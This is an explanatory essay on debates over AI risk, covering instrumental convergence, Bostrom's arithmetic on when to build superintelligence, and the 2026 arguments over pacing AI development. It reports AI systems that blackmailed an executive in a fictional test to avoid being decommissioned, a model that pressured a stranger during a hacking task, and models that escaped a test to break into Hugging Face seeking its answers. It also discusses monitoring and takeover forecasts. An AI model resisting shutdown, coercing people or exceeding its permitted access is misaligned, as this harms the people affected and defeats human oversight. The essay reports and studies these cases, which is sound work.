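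People do not have one final goal that determines all their others, and most want money or safety less once they have enough. A machine trained on many different tasks could turn out the same way. Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency that gets stronger the more single-mindedly a machine pursues its goal and the further ahead it plans. Engineers can reduce both, but customers are paying in large part for persistence and long-term planning.

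### What one percentage point is worth

Bostrom had earlier argued, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible, should try to make technological development safe rather than fast. He concluded this even though he thought delay would lose a vast number of lives. With very advanced technology, enormous numbers of people could live happily across the part of the universe that we can reach, so every year of delay loses the lives they would have lived in that year. He cautiously estimated the loss at a hundred trillion potential people for every second.

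His reason is that delay loses only part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length in exchange.

Ten million years is the lowest answer, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival would otherwise be 50%, raising it to 51% is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

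Nobody proposes to wait that long. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause is worth having if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a hundred million, and a mistake if it raises the risk by that much, for example by leaving people exposed to a war or a plague that better technology would have prevented. Speed therefore matters very little compared with whether a particular delay makes the outcome safer. Joy and Kurzweil had disagreed about that question, and the astronomy does not help to answer it.

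The result rests on the ethical assumption that the lives of future people count fully. This means that a life 500 million years from now counts as much as one today, and that it is a loss if someone who could have lived never does. Many people accept the first claim and reject the second, since someone who is never born cannot complain of it. If only people now alive count, the billion years drop out of the calculation and the people who die during the delay matter a great deal. Bostrom later did that calculation too. An economist might instead discount the future. At 1% a year, all future years together are worth only about a hundred of today's, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year.

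Bostrom's sum also counts happy lives regardless of who controls them. A billion years in which machines kept people as content as Butler's horses and dogs might therefore score close to the maximum. It would not score so high if being kept is itself a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is part of what "existential risk" means, but the word "potential" is vague enough to support either view.

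### Pinker's reply

In October 2017 the European Parliament's science and technology panel held a workshop on whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. The main speaker, Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, thought the fear of superintelligence rested on a confusion.

Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, which is separate from wanting anything. In his view, people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, gave our ancestors both. Engineers design machines and have no reason to give them that wish.

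Pinker's reassuring argument is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence brings neither good will nor ill will. It works well against films about robot uprisings and against Turing's casual remark that machines would at some stage take control. But the paperclip machine takes control without any wish to dominate, because control is useful for making paperclips. Showing that a machine lacks that wish therefore does not show that it would leave people in charge.

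Pinker also argued that a machine clever enough to rearrange the planet would be clever enough to understand what its owner meant by an order for paperclips, since grasping what people mean is part of intelligence. This is a good answer to Wiener's stories about wishes that come true too literally, and language models support it, since they are rather good at telling what people mean. But a machine can understand an intention without acting on it. When Järviniemi and his colleagues questioned Claude Mythos 5, it could often recognise that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway.

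Pinker's argument about which machines to worry about is stronger. The convergent means help only a system that makes plans and acts on them in the world. Power would not help a program that translates menus. Nobody is obliged to build systems that plan and act, although by 2026 every leading company was selling them.

*¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"; Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), the Parliament's Spanish translation, contains the other speakers' papers. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, went further than Pinker, dismissing the existential threat as fantasy and writing that nothing showed that a superintelligence would want to hurt us. He argued that people would shape AI to suit their needs, as they have shaped crops and pets, and that our cats and dogs are not planning to kill us. Butler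 had used the same comparison in 1863, but with people in the place of the animals. Breeding did make dogs friendly, but it took thousands of years, and owners could deal with a vicious dog because they were cleverer than it was, an advantage people would not have over a superintelligence.

Bentley also thought an AI could not run out of control because intelligence grows only under pressure from hard and varied problems. He was right that a number-plate reader, left to itself, will never become anything else. But companies now deliberately train their models on harder and more varied problems every year, so they keep meeting his condition for growth.

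Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, gave the workshop a more cautious answer. According to STOA (2017), the panel's own account, he said the chance of a very bad outcome might be small and was poorly understood, but that the outcome would be grave enough to take the risk seriously. This view is compatible with Pinker's argument.

### Conditional optimism

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, also spoke at the workshop. In *Scaling Up Humanity* he complained that researchers had lately written a good deal about the risks of AI but very little that was systematic about its possible long-term benefits. He called his position conditional optimism. He wanted to describe what people could expect if they first solved certain problems, without predicting a good outcome.

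The most important of these conditions is solving the control problem, also called alignment. In Brundage's version, AI systems must also avoid doing damage while they learn, misunderstanding what people ask, and resisting control. People would also have to prevent a few owners from gathering undue power and wealth, and avoid races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. Brundage then assumed that all these conditions had been met and described three benefits.

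Machines would do tasks faster. Once a program can do something well, its owner can copy it as often as the hardware allows, so even a small improvement in machine translation soon reaches millions of people. Brundage expected the same of science and engineering, where he saw no clear limits except those of physics, and he did not regard ageing as a permanent part of human life.

The second benefit he described, better coordination, is less familiar. Many conflicts resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two countries, for example, would both be safer if they disarmed, but neither can be sure that the other is not cheating. Brundage thought AI could watch for cheating on a larger scale than human inspectors can, perhaps with cheap drones, and so make treaties on weapons or the environment easier to keep. Outsiders could audit the monitoring program's code to make sure that no official saw the data.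 Homomorphic encryption could let the program analyse the data without decrypting it.

This partly answers the objection that enforcing Joy's ban would have required inspectors everywhere. An inspector who can read your letters has power over you even if he is discreet, while a program that reports only breaches of the treaty has much less. But whoever defines a breach can widen the definition later. Brundage warned that automated surveillance and coercion could also support an authoritarian state of unprecedented stability.

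The third benefit is a society of leisure in which nobody has to work for a good standard of living. Brundage argued that everyone's life in it could be at least as good as the best life anyone has had so far. Like Wilde, he wanted leisure to rest on machines instead of slaves, and he hoped that engineers could design the machines so that they cannot suffer. He also saw no contradiction in a highly intelligent system working for people's welfare without resenting it. This directly contradicts Wiener's view of the clever slave.

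The conditions are the best part of the paper. Earlier optimists had usually mentioned one and passed over the others. Wilde cared about who owned the machines, and Good about whether they were docile. But Brundage gave no figures for how likely the conditions were to be met, so someone who thinks people have a 5% chance of solving the control problem can agree with nearly everything he wrote and still want AI development to stop. He wrote that he knew of no reason why the political difficulties should be insurmountable, which is weaker than having a reason to expect people to overcome them.

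He also assumed that each of the three benefits required AI. That may be true of the fastest scientific progress, but it is doubtful for leisure. He partly conceded this by allowing that politics alone could produce a leisured society, though with a lower standard of living.

### Teaching a machine why

In 2017 Brundage could only assume that somebody would learn to give machines the right goals. Many researchers then expected machines to learn the way AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody could see how such a system would pick up human values. Language models learn first from vast amounts of human writing, and get some grasp of human values in the process. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that this has greatly reassured some researchers. In January David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his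 estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

This does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals are possible. But the evidence about which goals training tends to produce has changed. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues published some of the most detailed evidence yet in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to correct a failure that Anthropic had found the year before. In a fictional test, some models blackmailed an executive after learning from the company email they were handling that he was about to wipe them and was having an affair.

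One model reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This closely matches the instrumental convergence argument. Nobody had given the model a goal of surviving or having power over Kyle, but it concluded that it needed both, which poses a problem for Pinker's argument.

Kutasov and his colleagues, however, think the model took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as artificial intelligences do in science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model was imitating a schemer, which is a different fault from scheming and may be easier to correct, though the effect on Kyle would be the same.

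The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different collections of text. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
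| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The plain examples helped surprisingly little. Each showed an AI behaving well in a situation much like the tests, yet the model still misbehaved two-thirds as often as before. Adding the reasons produced most of the improvement. The advice worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though it never showed an AI facing a temptation of its own.

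The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote each answer, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why), and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out this last step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

A model that practises on similar tests may learn only to pass the test, so Kutasov and his colleagues also ran a broader audit of behaviour, in which the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had already trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests. This nearly eliminated the blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations the model misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

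In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories in which AIs behave well. Many of the stories were about everyday situations, such as a difficult conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the documents lasted through later training.

The young Yudkowsky might have taken some comfort from these experiments. Teaching moral reasoning to a machine that has learned from human writing seems to improve its conduct, so reasoning and conduct are not as separate as Bostrom's axes might suggest. But people chose the reasons the machine was taught, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the method would work less well with a worse constitution.

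Kutasov and his colleagues also list limits to their results. They tested a small number of situations, mostly on models smaller than Anthropic's largest, and did not expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem. Anthropic had applied these techniques to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, presumably including Mythos 5. Two months later, during a long and frustrating hacking task, Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a stranger. If it had been trained with these techniques, whatever it had learned about blackmail did not carry over to that task.

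In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey judged that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas did carry over to blackmail, and the best training methods that AI agents devised for Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given kind of training will carry over.

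Tests are an uncertain guide to how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reason a good deal about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one would expect the reverse. Tests can therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use, but the models that did better in tests still tended to do better outside them.

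In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) argued that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but said he was still very worried about later ones. One reason to share his worry, according to Lindsey, is that the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for people to check. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to monitor the activity inside a model, so that people can catch bad intentions the model never puts into words.

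## 2023 to 2026: whether to build superintelligence quickly or slowly

AI companies keep building more capable models although alignment research is unfinished. Since 2023 people have argued mainly about how fast those companies should go. Some want to move quickly because patients will die waiting for cures, while others fear an accident that would kill everybody. By late 2026 several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace.

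### Reasons to hurry

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, argued for speed in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. Max More had argued much the same against Joy in 2000. In another essay that year, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen dismissed the danger because AI is code that people own and control, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Samuel had made the same argument in reply to Wiener, and it has the same gap, since a program can do damage without being alive or wanting anything.

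Andreessen is right that delaying a cure can kill people. But the software in the Swedish breast-screening trial is far from superintelligence, and a pause on stronger models need not take it away from anyone. And if, as he argues, people who delay a cure are responsible for the deaths that follow, then people who rush into an accident are also responsible for the deaths it causes.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the danger more seriously in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), an essay named after Brautigan's poem. He expected powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He reasoned that much of the progress in biology comes from a few inventions, such as gene editing, made by small numbers of very able people, so many more able minds should make many more such inventions. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared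 these machines to a new country of 10 million people who could all win Nobel Prizes in any field. He expected at most a tenfold speedup, because cell growth and clinical trials take time however clever the scientist is.

Like Good in 1962, Amodei attached a condition to his medical hopes, in his case that people manage the risks.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected the change to be easy to live through. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started, but that people adapt to almost anything. Exponential growth looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on the curve, so he expected each new wonder to become routine. This is a less alarming version of Good's loop. Altman's argument holds if each doubling of ability takes about as long as the one before, but if the doublings get shorter, people have less time to adapt.

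Some evidence now suggests that progress has sped up. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tests very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping to build them. This could be a one-off jump or the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion. Outsiders cannot easily judge which, because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

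By July 2026 Altman had changed his emphasis. He said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

### A ban, or a world that changes slowly anyway

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky helped found, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Engineers train such a system, they say, but do not choose what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which in effect trained people to like energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy, and a superintelligence's wants might match its training just as loosely. They argue that it would satisfy those wants by taking resources people need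 to live, and that people would not get a second attempt because it would not let them correct it.

The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence and Wiener's point that criticism can come too late. Its steps are plausible, but the conclusion is nearly certain only if every step is. If each of four steps had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have a 41% chance, which most people would still consider reason enough to stop.

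The step about wants is the most disputed. Anthropic's experiments with moral advice suggest that training can bring a model's conduct fairly close to what its makers intend. The attack by Mythos 5 suggests that such training can fail under pressure, though neither finding has been tested on a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose relinquishment, as Joy did, but with a clearer target. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They apparently want superintelligence eventually, after a long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would help people prepare. Good had proposed much the same thing as a fallback in 1962.

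In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

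This is Brown and Duguid's argument from 2000 without their mistaken assumption that machines would remain unintelligent. It is convincing for hospitals and courts, which take years to adopt new technology, but less so for AI research, because a company can use a newly trained model to work on the next one the same day. METR's finding does not settle the matter, because it concerns well-specified tests, on which Kapoor and his colleagues would expect fast progress.

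### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's paper makes the most careful case for haste. He had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed if future generations count. This time he counts only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

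The average person has about 40 years left to live, since world life expectancy is about 73 and half of all people are younger than about 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

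If building superintelligence at once has a chance *x* of killing everybody immediately, people have an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years left to live. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a 90% risk of extinction gives an average of 140 years.

The figure of 97% depends heavily on those extra centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The figure also assumes that a year in the distant future matters as much to you as next year. If you care 3% less about each further year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 of today's years and an average of 1,400 is worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%.

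Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore tries versions in which each extra year matters less than the one before. These favour somewhat more caution but do not overturn his result.

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. Unlike a heart patient, who decides about his own heart, a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused it. Max More's argument for taking risks for the sake of progress also left out consent.

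### Why a short wait can be better

The 97% comes from comparing superintelligence now with superintelligence never. If people can wait while researchers make it safer, waiting a little is often best. Suppose the risk is 20% today and halves every year, and that 2.5% of people die each year, which is how Bostrom represents a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

| Wait before launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Chance of surviving both |
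|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 10% | 88% |
| 2 years | 95% | 5% | 90.4% |
| 3 years | 93% | 2.5% | 90.5% |
| 5 years | 88% | 0.6% | 88% |
| 10 years | 78% | 0.02% | 78% |

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best wait before launch at 2.6 years. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by ten percentage points, against a loss of about two and a half points from ordinary deaths. By the third year, the yearly gain and loss are nearly equal. Waiting ten years is slightly worse than launching at once, because more than a fifth of the people alive today would have died by then.

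In the model, if safety research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing and launching immediately is best, even at a 95% risk. If progress is extremely fast, the best wait is short because the risk soon becomes negligible. The best wait is longest when the rate of progress is between these extremes. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, for example, it is more than nine years.

However, the simple model overstates the harm of short delays. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die in a year, under 0.8% of the world's population rather than the model's 2.5%. Most deaths come late in life, but the model spreads them evenly over all ages. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best wait in the example rises from 2.6 years to a little over four.

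The best length of wait also differs from person to person. In this example, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about three years, and someone with five years left should want no wait. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor have most reason to want superintelligence soon. He is probably right about their chances of a longer life, but they may also care what happens to their grandchildren, and the launch date would be the same for everyone.

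Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable when the dangerous system exists but is not yet widely used, because researchers can then study the real thing. He summarises the case for building quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months of a pause, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. If the risk is 20% and the system would otherwise take five years to build, it is best in this version to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years early.

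This advice assumes that people can study the finished system safely, because in the model the launch is a single event and the system cannot kill anyone before then. Bostrom admits that reality may be more gradual. The trouble in July 2026 happened during tests, before any launch.

He also lists ways a pause could make things worse. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. The inspectors who enforce the pause may become a permanent means of control, as More feared in 2000. Bostrom therefore does not recommend any particular policy.

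### If future generations count

For someone who counts future generations, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity before the launch. Ordinary deaths during the wait are still bad, but they do not prevent the billions of years that may follow. The best time to launch is then roughly when another year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by less than the chance that a war, plague or other catastrophe destroys humanity that year.

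Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. This is an invented figure, but it shows how much depends on who counts.

| Who counts | Best wait if a 20% risk halves every year | Best wait if a 20% risk falls by a tenth every year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with 2.5% dying each year (Bostrom) | 2.6 years | 8 months |
| People alive now, with 0.8% dying each year | about 4 years | about 11 years |
| Everyone who may ever live | about 7 years | about 29 years |

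If safety improves quickly, the three answers are only a few years apart, so people who disagree deeply about ethics could agree on a pause of a few years. If it improves slowly, their ethical views put the answers decades apart.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder found it worrying that accepting a higher risk would be rational for people who care only about their own survival. A new safety technique might lead them to launch AGI sooner instead of more safely, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

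The limits Bostrom placed on his argument did not persuade Häggström, the statistician who had urged caution at the European Parliament's workshop. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for it. He is 58, and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether he reaches 65. He objects that somebody else is making the choice for him, when Bostrom presents it as a patient's own.

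### The letter of July 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 moved the argument from essays to proposals. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used an unknown flaw to get onto the internet, then concluded that Hugging Face might have the test's answers. Like Wiener's bottle factory, they were pursuing the goal people had given them.

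KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed similar cases in which their models had hacked outside organisations.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, such as ways to check that everyone is complying, but they did not ask for a pause.

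The signatories give the same reason Good gave in 1998 when he called people lemmings. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, even if all would prefer to slow down together. Good thought this made disaster unavoidable, but the signatories treat it as a coordination problem that governments might solve, perhaps with the kind of treaty monitoring Brundage had imagined.

They did not agree about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin without waiting for the government.

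### Amodei's two proposals

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large part of the world's computers.

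Amodei still thought AI might cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He therefore accepted that delay does the harm Andreessen described. But he thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first proposed one, because models were then too weak to deceive anybody. He thought studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom's argument for a late pause is similar, but in his simple model the passage of time alone lowers the risk, at a fixed rate each year. Amodei thinks the risk falls only if people do the right things with the time.

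Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and that OpenAI followed.

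Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. OpenAI soon did this, halting the release on 28 September of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

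Withholding a model protects the public from its faults but also deprives them of any benefit it would have brought. Withholding it does not by itself slow research, because the company may still use the model internally. Limits on using AI to build AI would slow the process that worries Amodei while leaving existing models available to hospitals and businesses. Andreessen's objection is therefore strongest against withholding models, which does less to slow an intelligence explosion.

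On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and let regulators block a model before training as well as before release. Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he lost that belief.

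He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would set a minimum length for each round, as the time needed to make chips does in the arithmetic of Good's intelligence explosion, so people would always have at least that long.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the plan. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators have not received everything that employee-level access should include, because companies want to protect their secrets.

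### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic took some steps on its own. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that had published a gloomy scenario called *AI 2027*, modelled the effect of the training delay in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026). In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is unsurprising because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped.

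If the superintelligence would end all death, delaying it by three days would mean about 510,000 more deaths, or roughly one in 16,000 of the people now alive. By Bostrom's way of counting, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 16,000. Its value depends almost entirely on what the staff do during it, because waiting alone would not lower the risk that much, though improving security and alignment might well do so.

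Outsiders cannot easily check that either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. This makes it more likely that the delay was real, because false statements in disclosures to investors carry legal risk.

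Some people thought these measures were far too small. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mother Jones calls forecasts this short outliers, even among people who fear extinction.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was less sure that a slowdown would be worth it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose preparing for one anyway. The government would define the thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

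### Whether China would overtake

Vinge argued in 1993 that a country which banned superhuman machines would only ensure that another country built them first. Donald Trump took a similar view when he answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the essay's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

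ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could no longer train on the output of American models and copy methods that others have shown to work. If American companies kept new models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

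This weakens the case against America alone slowing down for several months, but it does little to support the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. A country 14 months behind and working independently would have plenty of time to catch up during a ten-year pause, unless it had joined the ban.

The AI Futures Project wants both countries to pause frontier research for a couple of years. Under its plan, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, people would not have to give up prosperity, because existing models could support years of invention and growth once there are enough data centres to run them. If so, Andreessen's objection is much weaker, because most of the benefits would still arrive during the pause. The pause would still delay any cure that requires a more capable model, and nobody knows how many do. Semafor's writer compares the international cooperation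 in the plan to a fairy tale.

### Who should decide

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes harm more likely. But he does not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. Wilde had made a similar point about machines and their owners, though he also distrusted governments with economic power.

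Several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity. The nonprofits are asking the court to impose the kind of relinquishment Joy proposed, and they can quote the defendants about a danger that Joy had to persuade people was real. But the court has no authority over laboratories in China, so More's objection that only the responsible would disarm still applies.

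David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that companies shape regulations to suit themselves, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Sacks had made the same accusation against Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, in October 2025. His accusation resembles McCarthy's fear in the 1970s that campaigners wanted the power to approve or forbid research, but the campaigners Sacks accused own laboratories.

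Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Even if they are, the rules could still help Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, so it can afford inspectors more easily than a new company can.

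But parts of the plan would be odd for a company that only wanted protection. Regulators could block Anthropic's own models, and a compulsory wait would affect the companies with the strongest models most. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A better test than motive is whether the final rules apply only to the most powerful models or also burden small companies that pose no comparable danger.

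According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, people also argued in September about whether product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, would make new regulation unnecessary. Liability has the advantage that researchers don't need an official's approval. Amodei wants to keep it but thinks it is not enough. Liability works well for harm that a company can afford to pay for, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had compensated most of the victims, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

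## 2023 to 2026: whether people would be free under well-meaning machines

People on both sides of the dispute about pace mostly fear machines that do things nobody wanted. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people would not be free even if researchers took as long as they needed and the first superintelligence wished people well. He thinks worrying about how to make AI friendly is a distraction.

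### The pets of kind owners

Sparrow starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky made in 1970. Once computers got control, Minsky said, people would survive at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people have concluded that somebody must make the machines kind. Sparrow thinks they should object to being pets at all. His argument has four steps:

1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests and opinions.
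2. A superintelligence could do this, and people could not stop it.
3. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do but not what it can do.
4. People who lived under a friendly superintelligence would therefore not be free.

Sparrow's argument starts from Pettit's idea of freedom from domination. Its second step comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he is criticising. They think it vital to get a superintelligence's goals right because it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, a friendly machine refrains from "eating" us, as Sparrow puts it, only because it does not want to.

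A dog may roam the whole house, but only as long as its owner allows. Sparrow adds that dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and he expects we would pander to a superintelligence in the same way. We would fail what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which free citizens pass because they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

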